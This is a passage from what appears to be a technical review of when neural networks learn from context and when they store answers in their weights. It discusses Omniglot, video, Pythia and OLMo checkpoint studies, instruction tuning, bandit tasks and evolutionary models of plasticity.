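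The experiment is also a weak test of burstiness because packing changed the exponent by less than 3 percent. All the models trained on natural text, which is bursty regardless of packing.

### The same three properties in video

Yu and colleagues could change the data more drastically. They trained models to describe short video clips, such as someone cutting a carrot, after 16 other clips with descriptions. Half of those clips showed the same kind of action and half the same kind of object, but none showed both. The context was therefore bursty without containing the full answer. They then removed one property at a time and tested the models on new clips:

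| Change to the training data | Effect on ICL |
|---|---|
| Random clips in the context | Descriptions improved with up to four examples, then leveled off or got worse |
| Only the 100 most common actions | Much weaker |
| Only the 500 most common actions | Slightly weaker, but better descriptions without any examples |
| One standard term for each action and object | Usually slightly weaker |

With all three properties, descriptions kept improving as the number of examples grew. The result for 500 actions resembles the tradeoff on Omniglot, since a shorter tail of rare actions weakened ICL and strengthened what the model could do from its weights. However, cutting the list to 100 or 500 actions reduced both the number of classes and the skew, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models also contained a language model already trained on text, which Yu and colleagues left unchanged,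 so their results concern how to extend ICL to video, not how it first develops.

### Contrast among the examples

Every example in these video contexts was related to the query, which is not always ideal. Malu and colleagues found that language models trained only on similar examples became more prone to copying, while training on random examples made models use the context less. They tested four models, with up to five examples in the context, on tasks that included turning questions into database queries.

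If the test context contained a close match to the query, models trained on random examples did worse than models trained with no examples. Models trained only on similar examples did better with close matches but often worse without them. To detect copying, Malu and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples and checked whether a model gave an answer attached to an unrelated example.

The mixture that avoided both problems also included contexts with one similar example among random ones, and sometimes a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer. A model gains little from using the context when the examples are random, and gets little practice at ignoring irrelevant examples when all of them are relevant. In the mixed contexts, an example's similarity to the query indicates how useful it is.

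### Losing the ability to handle unseen words

A reader who has never seen the words in "the gluck is wug" can still tell that "gluck" is a noun. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models keep this ability throughout training. They used copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, saved at different points in training. They replaced the noun and adjective in such sentences with random embeddings, then used a simple classifier to read the part of speech from the model's internal activations. Accuracy rose early in training but had fallen to chance by the end. They also saw this decline in Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text.

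With real words, BERT came to depend more on the word itself and less on its position. In "The happy is dog," for instance, it increasingly represented "happy" as an adjective, even though the word stands where a noun should be. The benefit of context also shrank, and faster for common words than for rare ones.

The classifier may exaggerate the loss. It was trained on real words, so it could have learned to rely on their embeddings even if the model still represented position. But Anand and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a small network that gave its answers directly, without a classifier. That network often still used context for familiar words after it could no longer handle unseen ones, so the loss was narrower than a general fading of ICL. Weight decay did not prevent this loss.

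Resetting all of a network's word embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps forced it to use context. The right answers stayed the same, but the network kept losing what its embeddings stored about individual words. The resets also kept it from memorizing common words, so Anand and colleagues stopped them after a certain number of steps, a method they call temporary forgetting. The network then memorized the common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones.

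Researchers tried a related method on GPT-2. At each of 2,000 further training steps, they replaced the embeddings of about 10 percent of the tokens with random ones and restored the originals afterward. The model became much better at simple logic problems that contained an unseen word. It is not yet known whether resets would work when training a large model from scratch.

### In-context learning across training checkpoints

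Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested publicly released checkpoints of the Pythia models, which are copies saved during their 143,000 steps of training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. It was weaker for rare tokens, and the gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and then persisted. The models kept getting better at translating single words from a few examples until late in training. Their performance fluctuated on a task that required them to override memorized facts, but Niu and colleagues do not report a general decline of in-context learning.

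Pythia's training may have ended too early to show any fading. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) notes that Pythia trained on only about 10 percent as many tokens as OLMo, another open model. The newer OLMo-2 models trained on about 4 trillion tokens. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), they could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested. By 630 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model could also choose a label based on the item's class, and it still could at 3.9 trillion. Its average margin in favor of the right label fell from 0.86 to 0.72, but the test used only thirty prompts per condition, so the drop is weak evidence of fading. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned to choose labels by class.

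In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the model's ability to combine newly defined word endings was still improving near the end of the same 7-billion-parameter run. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must supply the fourth. For many big wugs, the right answer is "wug-or-nak," but a model that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um." The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't rely on an answer stored in its weights.

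| Tokens of training | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| 336 to 630 billion | The requested meaning began to influence the choice more than the closest example did |
| About 1.5 to 1.8 trillion | It chose the right answer from four options more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | It could write the right answer without being given options |

Of the sixteen other training series that Yang and colleagues examined, four clearly learned to choose the right combination, one did so partly, and eleven did not. Progress was not always steady. In SmolLM3, the closest example regained some influence later in training.

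These results count against a general loss of ICL within the usual length of training, but they don't show what would happen in a much longer run. Run lengths are also hard to compare. The OLMo-2 run took about 930,000 steps, less than 2 percent of the 50 million in the longest Omniglot runs, but each step covered about 4 million tokens, so the model processed over 100 times as many items in total as the models in those runs.

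### A rise and fall during instruction tuning

Large language models' reliance on context rises and then falls during instruction tuning, when developers train an existing model further on requests and suitable responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, gave models contexts that contradicted what they had memorized. Llama2-7B initially followed the context 30 percent of the time. This rose to 60 percent early in instruction tuning and then fell to about 35 percent, while the model's scores on standard tests kept improving. The same pattern appeared in two other models and on two other training datasets.

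Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in the model's use of context to examples in which the context repeats facts the model has already learned. If the context includes the fact that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the context to answer which instrument Emmy played. If it includes the same fact about Einstein, the model can answer from its weights. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss and push the model toward using the context. Once the model answers those well, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on its weights.

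This is close to what happened on Omniglot, where the model also came to rely on its weights while the weights and the context gave the same answer. Removing every example without a context did not prevent the decline, because some of the remaining contexts were redundant. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that which contexts are redundant depends on what the model has already learned. To address this, it proposes identifying the examples that depend on context for a particular model and marking them during training. But Goyal and colleagues measured which source a model follows when the context and the weights conflict. A model could follow its weights more often in such cases and still be able to learn a new task from examples.

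Redundant context can also have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained small models from scratch and found that longer contexts with more worked examples made the models depend more on those examples in tasks with strings and binary numbers. When the examples contradicted the usual rule, accuracy fell toward chance. An arithmetic task showed neither effect. The models probably relied on the examples because that was easier than learning the rule in the weights. If so, the outcome depends on which method training makes easier.

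### Why large models may keep in-context learning

Experiments on small networks suggest several reasons why ICL might last longer in large language models. Researchers have tested them to very different degrees:

| Possible reason | Evidence from small networks | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| A long tail of rare words and facts | More classes slowed the fading of ICL | The benefit of context faded more slowly for rare words in BERT, but the checkpoint studies did not vary the tail |
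| Little repetition of training text | ICL faded even when whole sequences almost never repeated | The checkpoint studies did not vary repetition |
| Weight decay | It preserved ICL on Omniglot but not the ability to handle unseen words | The checkpoint studies did not vary it |
| Tasks that only context can solve | Networks reached nearly perfect ICL when labels changed in every sequence | Further training on such tasks improved the use of context |

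Avoiding repeated documents is probably not enough, because the same fact can appear in many different documents, just as each Omniglot character kept the same label across sequences. A long tail does not guarantee good ICL for every word, since the Pythia models were worse at copying rare tokens.

The best-tested reason that language models learn from context is that some text can be predicted only from its context. For example, the name of a character in a new novel can't be in a model's weights before the model trains on that novel. Yang and colleagues tested which kinds of text help by training SmolLM2 models further. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did not learn to combine word endings from another billion tokens of text, even though some passages defined a term and later used it. It did learn from synthetic documents that defined endings and then required the model to predict them.

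Exercises based on definitions in real documents made the model better at following new meanings for labels, but not at combining endings, which it had not practiced. Discouraging attention to the closest example made copying harder for a smaller version of the model, but without practice at combining endings, it still did not produce the right combination.

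## Neural networks trained under controlled predictability

Researchers can set how often the right answer changes and how reliable the context is in small artificial tasks, but not when they train language models on ordinary text. A few studies have used such tasks to vary the quantities in the biological theory directly and see whether networks become learners or settle on fixed responses.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

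*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of two slot-machine arms to pull. The first arm always gives a reward of 0. The second gives random rewards around a mean *μ*, which stays the same throughout the agent's life but differs from one life to the next. Across lives, *μ* follows a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>p</sub>. The second arm is therefore worse in most lives but better in some, and an agent can find out which only by pulling it.

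A hardwired agent always takes the safe arm and earns 0. A learner pulls the risky arm *n* times, estimates its mean, and then stays with whichever arm looks better for the rest of its *T* pulls. The best amount of exploration is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big\{ -n + (T-n)\,\mathrm{E}\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu > 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The first term is the loss from exploring, since each pull of the risky arm loses 1 on average. In the second term, *P*(*μ̂* > 0) is the chance that the agent's estimate *μ̂* is positive, in which case the agent earns *μ* on every remaining pull. E is the average over all lives.

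The simplest case is one in which payoffs don't vary around the mean, so a single pull reveals it. The average gain on each later pull is then

$$g = \sigma_p\,\varphi(1/\sigma_p) - \Phi(-1/\sigma_p),$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the area under it to the left of a point. One exploratory pull pays for itself if (*T* − 1)*g* is greater than 1. Lange and Sprekeler don't give the following figures, but they follow from the formula:

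| Spread *σ*<sub>p</sub> | Lives in which the risky arm is better | Gain per later pull | Shortest life in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 pulls |

Experience is perfectly reliable in all three rows. But with a spread of 0.5, the safe arm is best in almost 98 percent of lives, so giving up even one pull to check is worthwhile only if the agent's life is very long.

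### Too slow to learn

Payoffs usually vary, and the agent then needs several pulls to estimate the mean. Lange and Sprekeler call the standard deviation of single payoffs *σ*<sub>l</sub> and use it as a stand-in for how hard the task is to learn. Suppose that *σ*<sub>p</sub> is 2 and *σ*<sub>l</sub> is 10. The formula then gives these expected totals (again, the example is not from the paper):

| Exploratory pulls | Life of 50 pulls | Life of 120 pulls | Life of 200 pulls |
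|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −6.0 | +1.1 | +9.1 |
| 18 | −12.8 | −1.4 | +11.7 |

In a life of 50 pulls, any fixed amount of exploration is a net loss. The risky arm is better in 31 percent of lives, and in those lives it returns about 1.3 per pull, or 64 in total. Identifying the better arm would therefore be valuable, but the agent can't do it soon enough to benefit.

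Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hardwiring should also include behavior that is "too complex to be learned within a reasonable time frame." Evolutionary arguments usually reserve it for behavior that is right in nearly every life. One factor in Stephens's model is how predictable conditions are within a lifetime. In Lange and Sprekeler's work, conditions are perfectly constant within each life, and instinct can still be better than learning.

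The formula slightly understates the value of learning because it fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop exploring after a few bad payoffs would lose less, so exploring should be worthwhile in somewhat shorter lifetimes than the formula implies.

### Networks that learn not to learn

To test whether training produces these strategies, Lange and Sprekeler used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. At each pull, the network received its previous choice, the payoff from that choice and a time stamp. Training adjusted the weights over 30,000 simulated lives to increase total payoff. The weights stayed fixed within each life, so the network could learn about the risky arm only through changes in its internal activity, as a transformer does in in-context learning (ICL).

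Networks trained on many combinations of *σ*<sub>p</sub> and *σ*<sub>l</sub> fell into the two regimes that the formula predicts, as measured by how often each one pulled a risky arm whose mean was −1. Some explored and then settled on an arm, while others always took the safe arm, even in lives where the risky one was better. Longer lives shifted the boundary so that networks also learned in noisier and less varied environments.

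Near the boundary where exploring becomes better than not exploring, chance affected which strategy a network learned. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds, on a setting where exploring was slightly better. Some never pulled the risky arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

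The column for 120 pulls in the table above suggests why. Ten exploratory pulls are best, but two are worse than none. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that explores only a little will usually improve by exploring less, until it doesn't explore at all. One that happens to start out exploring more can improve by moving toward ten pulls.

Kozielska and Weissing faced a similar obstacle with their simulated animals. In populations that started with random networks, learning was useless at first, so the learning period could shrink to zero before learning became useful. They therefore fixed the period at 20 samples for the first 10,000 generations. Even then, some populations lost the ability to learn under conditions where others kept it, which may have lowered their fitness. A single network or population near the boundary is therefore weak evidence about which strategy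 is best there.

Lange and Sprekeler also tested a task with more than two sensible strategies. An agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid that contained three rewards it couldn't see. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of 11. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to the starting corner and could go back for more.

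Agents trained on short lives walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those trained on longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest lives searched for the largest. Agents that had found a larger reward went back to the small one when they no longer had time to reach the larger one. But each strategy suited the lifetime used in training, and agents earned less per step when the test lifetime was much shorter or longer.

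### Evolving the speed of learning

In the bandit, a small change in conditions can switch the best strategy from no exploration to a lot. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, found a more gradual change when they let the speed of learning evolve. Their simulated agents predict the value of foods made of several ingredients. After each prediction, an agent receives the food's true value with noise and corrects its estimates of the ingredients' values. The true values switch at random between two sets during the agent's life.

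Each agent starts with estimates halfway between the two sets. The learning rate determines how strongly each error changes these estimates. A genetic algorithm adjusts this rate by copying the best agents with small mutations. Faster learning evolved when the two sets differed more, and slower learning when the feedback was noisier. When the sets were fairly similar and the feedback was very noisy, the learning rate fell to about zero and the agents kept their inherited estimates for life.

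As the values switched more often, the evolved learning rate first rose quickly, then declined to zero. When switches are rare, agents have time to learn slowly and accurately. More frequent switches favor faster learning, but if the values switch almost constantly, an estimate is out of date before the agent can use it. This fits the theory's claim that learning needs some regularity within a lifetime.

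These agents received feedback whether or not they learned from it, which may be why their learning rate could fall smoothly to zero. An agent in the bandit, however, has to give up payoffs before it has learned anything useful, so a little learning can be worse than none.

### Sine waves and changing labels

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, used small four-layer transformers to test their comparison between evolution and training. They trained each network for 50,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences. All the sequences in a batch shared one environment, like animals of the same generation, and the environment could change before the next batch. Ku and colleagues varied the stability of the environment, which corresponds to fixity, and the reliability of the context.

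In the first task, each batch had its own sine wave,

$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t).$$

The context contained ten points from the wave with random noise added to their heights, and the network had to predict the exact height at another position. The variance of the noise, *σ*², sets reliability, so a smaller *σ*² means a more reliable context. Stability is a number *α* from 0 to 1 that determines how much of the old wave carries over:

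$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Here *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the wave's amplitude and phase, and *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is a new random pair, with an amplitude between 0.5 and 1.5 and any phase. At *α* = 0 each batch's wave is unrelated to the others, and at *α* = 1 the wave never changes.

The second task used the 1,623 Omniglot characters, each labeled 0 or 1. From one batch to the next, each label stayed the same with probability *p* and flipped otherwise. Stability is *α* = 2*p* − 1, the correlation between a character's labels in successive batches. The context contained two labeled characters. One was from the query's class, and its label was correct with probability *ρ*, so the context was useless at *ρ* = 0.5.

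Ku and colleagues combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability for each task, and added nine settings that varied the number of characters. They ran each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 819 runs.

At intervals during training, they gave the network a context from a new, randomly chosen task, without noise or wrong labels. They compared its answer with two targets: the answer for the new task, which a network using ICL would give, and the answer for the current training environment, which a network using in-weights learning (IWL) would give. If *E*<sub>ICL</sub> and *E*<sub>IWL</sub> are the errors relative to these targets, the ICL preference score is

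$$S_{\text{ICL}} = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that the wave in the context has a height of 0.8 at the query's position, while the current training wave has a height of −0.4 there. A network that answers 0.7 has squared errors of 0.01 and 1.21, so its score is 0.99. One that answers 0.2 is equally far from both targets and scores 0.5. Scores above 0.5 therefore indicate a preference for ICL, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly says that they indicate a preference for IWL.

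The score measures which source a network follows, not how well it does the task. A score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the network combines the two sources. For example, if *α* is 0 and *ρ* is 0.5 in the Omniglot task, neither past labels nor the context carries any information, and a network that gives each label a probability of one half scores 0.5.

### What the networks preferred at the end of training

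The main results agree with the biological theory:

| Condition | Sine waves | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stability | Less ICL, with a steep drop near *α* = 1 | Little effect up to about *α* = 0.95, and a steep drop near 1 |
| More reliable context | More ICL, mainly at low and moderate stability | More ICL, and the main influence up to about *α* = 0.95 |
| Perfect stability | IWL, however little noise there was | IWL, unless the context was always right |

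The exception in the table is the Omniglot task with *α* = 1 and *ρ* = 1. The labels never changed, so the theory would predict IWL if using the context had any drawback, but the networks still strongly preferred ICL. Since both strategies always gave the right answer, Ku and colleagues suggest that the preference depended on how hard each one was to acquire or carry out.

Training may also have ended too soon to show which strategy the networks would eventually use. Each run used 6.4 million sequences, compared with 1.6 billion in the longest runs by Singh and colleagues, where ICL faded even though the context always contained the right answer. The learning rate also followed a cosine decay. If it decayed to zero, it was below 3 percent of its peak for the last 5,000 steps, so a network could appear to have settled on a strategy only because its weights had almost stopped changing.

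### Higher stability also means less variety

The sine task has a further complication that Ku and colleagues don't discuss. The following calculation is not in their paper but follows from their rule for updating the wave. Let *V* be the long-run variance of the amplitude or phase, and *V*<sub>0</sub> its variance when every batch has a new wave. The variance settles where

$$V = \alpha^2 V + (1-\alpha)^2 V_0,$$

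which gives

$$V = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,V_0.$$

Raising *α* therefore makes the waves more alike over the whole of training, as well as making each wave more like the one before:

| Stability *α* | Variance left | Standard deviation of the phase | Batches until the correlation halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 104° | – |
| 0.5 | 33% | 60° | 1 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 35° | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 17° | 14 |
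| 0.99 | 0.5% | 7° | 69 |

Each new wave is an average of the old one and a random one, which pulls the waves toward the middle of the range, where the amplitude is 1 and the phase is half a circle. The wave there is −sin *x*. At *α* = 0.99, a network that always answered −sin *x*, regardless of the context or recent changes, would have an average squared error of only about 0.008. Fitting a wave to ten points with noise of standard deviation 0.2 would give roughly the same error.

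Raventós and colleagues found that in regression, lower task diversity favors memorizing even when tasks change from one sequence to the next. The decline of ICL in the sine task could therefore come from greater stability, lower diversity or both. The score can't separate these causes, because the test contexts come from the full range of waves, while the current training wave is always near the middle when *α* is high. A network that has stored only −sin *x* will be much closer to the IWL target, so it will appear to have stored the current environment.

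A small change to the rule would separate the two effects. If *m* is the middle of the range, the update

$$\theta_t = m + \alpha(\theta_{t-1} - m) + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,(\varepsilon_t - m)$$

keeps the variance the same at every *α* below 1. Researchers could then raise stability without making the waves more alike. At *α* = 1, both versions of the rule keep the first wave for the whole run, so the result for perfect stability always combines no change with no variety.

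### How long a label lasts

The Omniglot task avoids this problem for every *α* below 1, because each character has the label 0 half of the time in the long run. But *α* describes change from one training step to the next, and a network learns very little about most characters in a single step. A batch has 128 queries for 1,623 characters, so if the queries are spread evenly, each character is the query about once every 13 steps.

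The correlation between a character's current label and its label *k* steps ago is *α*<sup>*k*</sup>. From this we can work out how much practice a network gets before a label becomes outdated, and how often a perfect memory of the character's latest query would give the right label. Ku and colleagues don't report these figures:

| Stability *α* | Steps until the correlation halves | Queries per character in that time | Accuracy of a perfect memory |
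|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 55 | 99% |

At an *α* of 0.95, only one label in 40 flips at each step, but one query per character is far too little practice for a network that learns by small weight updates to store the labels. Even if the network could store each label perfectly after a single query, a context that is right more than 80 percent of the time would be a better guide than the stored label.

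This explains why stability had so little effect below about 0.95. The networks had no chance to memorize the labels, so memorization wasn't an equally available alternative to ICL. The steep drop in ICL near *α* = 1 is also less abrupt than it appears, because raising *α* from 0.95 to 0.999, a change of less than 0.05, gives the networks about 50 times as much practice at memorizing each label.

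In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, too, inherited predictions worked well only when selection could keep up with the changes. The same value of *α* could describe an environment that is stable for one learner but chaotic for another, so to compare fixity across animals and networks, we need to measure it relative to how quickly genes or weights can follow a change.

### Which strategy comes first

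The strategies also appeared in a different order in the two tasks. In the Omniglot task with perfectly stable labels, networks typically preferred ICL early in training and then shifted toward IWL. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to genetic assimilation. In the sine task at *α* = 0.8, the preference for ICL started lower and rose gradually, especially when there was little noise.

In the early phase of the sine task, the networks probably learned the average wave. They can't have memorized the current wave, because it changed substantially within a few steps. At *α* = 0.8, a fixed answer proportional to −sin *x* would account for about two-thirds of the variation in the heights, so it would greatly reduce the loss before the network had learned to use the context. Ku and colleagues similarly describe this phase as a simple global solution that comes before the more complex machinery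 for ICL.

They explain both orders with their relative-cost hypothesis, which is that a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, even if another would be better in the long run. Memorizing the labels of 1,623 characters takes a lot of training, while copying the label of a matching character may be easier to learn. For sine waves, memorizing is easier, because the network can store one average wave instead of learning to fit any wave to ten points.

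To test this, Ku and colleagues made memorizing easier by reducing the number of characters in steps from 1,623 to 100, while keeping *α* at 0.999 and *ρ* at 0.95. With 100 characters, the order reversed. Networks preferred IWL first, and their preference for ICL then gradually rose.

The early part of this result supports the hypothesis well. But with fewer characters, the network had fewer labels to store and was also shown each character 16 times as often. The experiment shows that memorizing happens sooner when it is easier, but not which change made it easier.

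The later rise of ICL is harder to explain by how easy each strategy is to learn. With 100 characters, a perfect memory of each character's latest label would be right 99.9 percent of the time, while the context was right only 95 percent of the time. IWL was easier to learn and potentially more accurate, so it is not obvious why a network that had already memorized the labels would switch to ICL.

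The falling learning rate might explain the rise, but Ku and colleagues did not test this. At *α* = 0.999, each label flips about 2.5 times on average during the last 5,000 steps. Early in training, a network can update its stored labels quickly enough to keep up. When the learning rate is close to zero, it can't, so its stored labels become less accurate while the context remains 95 percent reliable. Its IWL score would then fall even if it had not become any better at ICL. Repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate would test this explanation.

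### Does the cost measure explain the order?

Ku and colleagues measure the cost of acquiring a strategy by its prequential codelength. This is the sum of a network's losses on successive batches, each calculated before the network trains on that batch:

$$C = \sum_t L_t(\theta_{t-1}).$$

Here *L*<sub>*t*</sub> is the loss on batch *t*, and *θ*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are the weights after the previous batch. The name comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver train identical networks as the data arrive, *C* is the length of the message the sender needs to transmit all the right answers. A network that learns quickly soon predicts most of them, so the message is short.

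According to the conference slides by Ku and colleagues, this measure gives opposite cost profiles for the two tasks, which matches the opposite orders in which the strategies appear. But a sum of losses during training largely measures how fast a network learns. If the costs came from the same runs they are meant to explain, the explanation would amount to saying that the strategy a network learns sooner comes first.

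The claim would be more informative if researchers measured how fast a network learns each strategy on a separate task that only that strategy can solve. It would then predict that the strategy learned faster on its own also appears first when both are possible. This prediction could be wrong, because strategies can help or hinder each other. For example, Singh and colleagues found that a network acquired in-context learning much more slowly when memorizing was useless than when both strategies worked. Measuring in-context learning alone would therefore have overestimated the time the network needed to acquire it when both worked.

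Even an accurate prediction of this kind would not explain why one strategy is faster to learn. The experiment with fewer characters is stronger evidence on that point, because we can expect, without measuring any loss, that 100 labels will be easier to memorize than 1,623.

Two of the theories of task diversity estimate difficulty more independently. Nguyen and Reddy based their estimate on separately trained perceptrons. Wurgaft and colleagues based theirs on the compressed size of each strategy's code and data, which doesn't involve any network's training loss.

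However, Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit the exponent in their complexity penalty to the networks' predictions. The fitted exponent was smaller for networks with wider perceptron layers. This makes sense if larger networks learn complex strategies more easily, but it could not have been predicted from the compressed size alone.

For the Omniglot task, a comparable test would measure how long networks take to memorize different numbers of characters when the context is useless, and how long they take to learn ICL when labels change at every step. Researchers could use those times to predict the number of characters at which the order of the two strategies reverses, before training a network on the combined task.

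## Where the comparison between evolution and training holds and where it fails

To carry a prediction over from animals to networks, we need a counterpart in training for each variable in the biological theory:

| Variable for animals | Counterpart in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixity | How often a class keeps its label from one training sequence to the next | Weights change slowly, so even a label that rarely changes may change too often to memorize |
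| Reliability | How often the context contains a matching example with the right label | A network can often detect that an example is missing, but not that its label is wrong |
| Lifespan | Length of the context | A longer context contains more examples but often only one question |
| Cost of plasticity | Difficulty of acquiring each strategy | The biological cost recurs in every generation, while a network acquires a strategy once |

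*How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* describes simulations that treat the speed of evolution as a learning rate. Populations with a high rate adapted to each new environment in turn, while those with a low rate couldn't keep up and evolved plasticity that worked across all the environments. If networks behave the same way, lowering the learning rate should push them toward in-context learning (ICL) even on the same data.

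Lifespan is a poor match for context length. A longer life favors learning because the animal can use what it has learned more often. But when Nguyen and Reddy doubled the context length, it took about 2.7 times as many item-label pairs for ICL to develop instead of memorization. Each context was still followed by a single query, so the extra examples gave the network more to search through but no more chances to use what it found. A better counterpart to lifespan is the number of answers a network gives from one context. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, where every pull earned a payoff, longer lives favored learning.

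Ku and colleagues measured the cost of acquiring each strategy by adding up the loss over training runs that strongly favored it. For ICL, the task changed completely with every batch and the context was perfectly reliable. For in-weights learning (IWL), the task never changed and the context was useless or very noisy. Because these runs were separate from the ones the costs were meant to explain, the explanation is less circular. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower cost appeared first.

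Difficulty of acquisition still differs from *c*, the disadvantage in the simple rule *r* − *c* > *f*, which an animal bears in every generation. It is more like a shortage of useful mutations, which delays a trait without making it less useful once it has evolved. It should therefore influence which strategy comes first, but which one lasts should depend more on recurring disadvantages such as *c*.

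### What the theory predicts for each property of the data

Giving each class several labels creates real change of the kind the theory describes, so the rule predicts in-context learning (ICL). Chan and colleagues (2022) found that more labels per class strengthened ICL.

The cue is available in bursty sequences. If 90 percent of sequences are bursty and labels never change, a network that uses only the context has a reliability of about 0.9, while fixity is 1. The rule then predicts memorizing even if in-context learning (ICL) has no penalty. At that share, Chan and colleagues' networks nevertheless relied more on ICL than on memorizing. Some of them moved toward memorizing as training continued, so the rule may correctly predict where training ends up, but it doesn't predict the long period of ICL before that.

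The number of classes affects neither fixity nor reliability. The simplest biological models have a single decision that every animal faces, so they leave out how often an animal meets each situation. Ku and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed for every character to appear at least once grows faster than the number of characters. The usual approximation is *N* log *N*, so covering all 1,623 characters takes about 12,000 queries, while covering 100 takes only about 460.

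Rarity weakens selection too. Suppose the right innate response to a certain predator raises fitness by 1 percent for animals that meet that predator, but only one animal in 1,000 ever does. The average advantage is then 0.001 percent. In a population of 10,000, chance would affect the spread of a gene for that response more than selection would. An ability to learn about many rare dangers could have a much larger total advantage.

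Varied handwriting is harder to classify in these terms because it makes the context effectively less reliable but also makes stored labels harder to apply. The theory can't predict which effect is larger without a separate measure of each.

### A tie between memory and context

When Singh and colleagues (2023) observed ICL fading, every context contained the right label and the labels never changed. Reliability and fixity were both 1, so the condition for learning becomes

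$$1 - c > 1.$$

This can't hold unless *c* is negative. The two strategies tie if ICL has no recurring penalty, and memorizing wins if it has any. On this view, ICL's appearance is more surprising than its fading.

*The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* simulated populations in which an animal's trait depended on ten genes with fixed effects and ten whose effects varied with the environment. After 1,000 generations of constant conditions, the best value of the trait shifted once and then stayed the same. In populations that survived, plasticity usually rose quickly over the first 25 generations. It then remained if it neither directly reduced fitness nor added random errors to development. Otherwise, fixed genetic effects replaced it over hundreds of generations. When the plastic genes had only small effects, the fixed genes brought the trait to its new best value before much plasticity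 had evolved.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning (ICL) in networks lasted when the context contained an exact copy of the query and faded when it didn't, much as plasticity declined when it made development less accurate. ICL never appeared if the networks learned the memorizing strategy first.

The researchers who ran the simulations doubt that this kind of assimilation is common in nature, because few environments stay constant for hundreds of generations. Training data can keep the same statistics for millions of steps, so a slow replacement that environmental change would usually interrupt in nature can finish in a network.

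When fixity and reliability are equal, the result depends on small effects that the simple rule leaves out, so other models give different results. In *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, simulated gene networks in a high-fat environment correctly switched off fat production. The switch soon decayed because mutations accumulated in it, even though plasticity carried no fitness penalty. Weight decay can have a similar effect on a neural network by shrinking weights that no longer do much to reduce the loss. But in *Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms*, plasticity with no fitness penalty settled above zero even in a constant environment.

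### Populations and error signals

Natural selection acts on a population through the number of offspring each animal leaves, which doesn't reveal which genes were responsible. Gradient descent adjusts a single network and calculates a separate slope for every weight. This looks like a fundamental difference, but the two processes have a common mathematical form. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* writes the change that selection makes to a population's average traits as

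$$\Delta\theta = P\alpha.$$

Here *α* measures how strongly fitness rises with each trait, and *P* describes how much the traits vary in the population and how they vary together. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the slope of the loss by a learning rate instead of by *P*. Selection can move a population up the fitness gradient without any animal calculating it. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) similarly describes selection as moving a population along a gradient whose geometry depends on the population's variation.

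Unlike selection, gradient descent doesn't depend on this variation. If all animals have the same version of a gene, selection can't improve it until a mutation occurs, while gradient descent can change any weight that affects the loss. Otwinowski and colleagues also show that selection reduces diversity as it raises fitness, so it uses up the variation it depends on. All the sequences in a training batch run through the same weights, so they are more like genetically identical water fleas in different ponds than a genetically varied population.

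*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* shows that randomly mutating a single network, and accepting each mutation with a probability that depends on its effect, approximates gradient descent. But more complicated methods, such as those with populations of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

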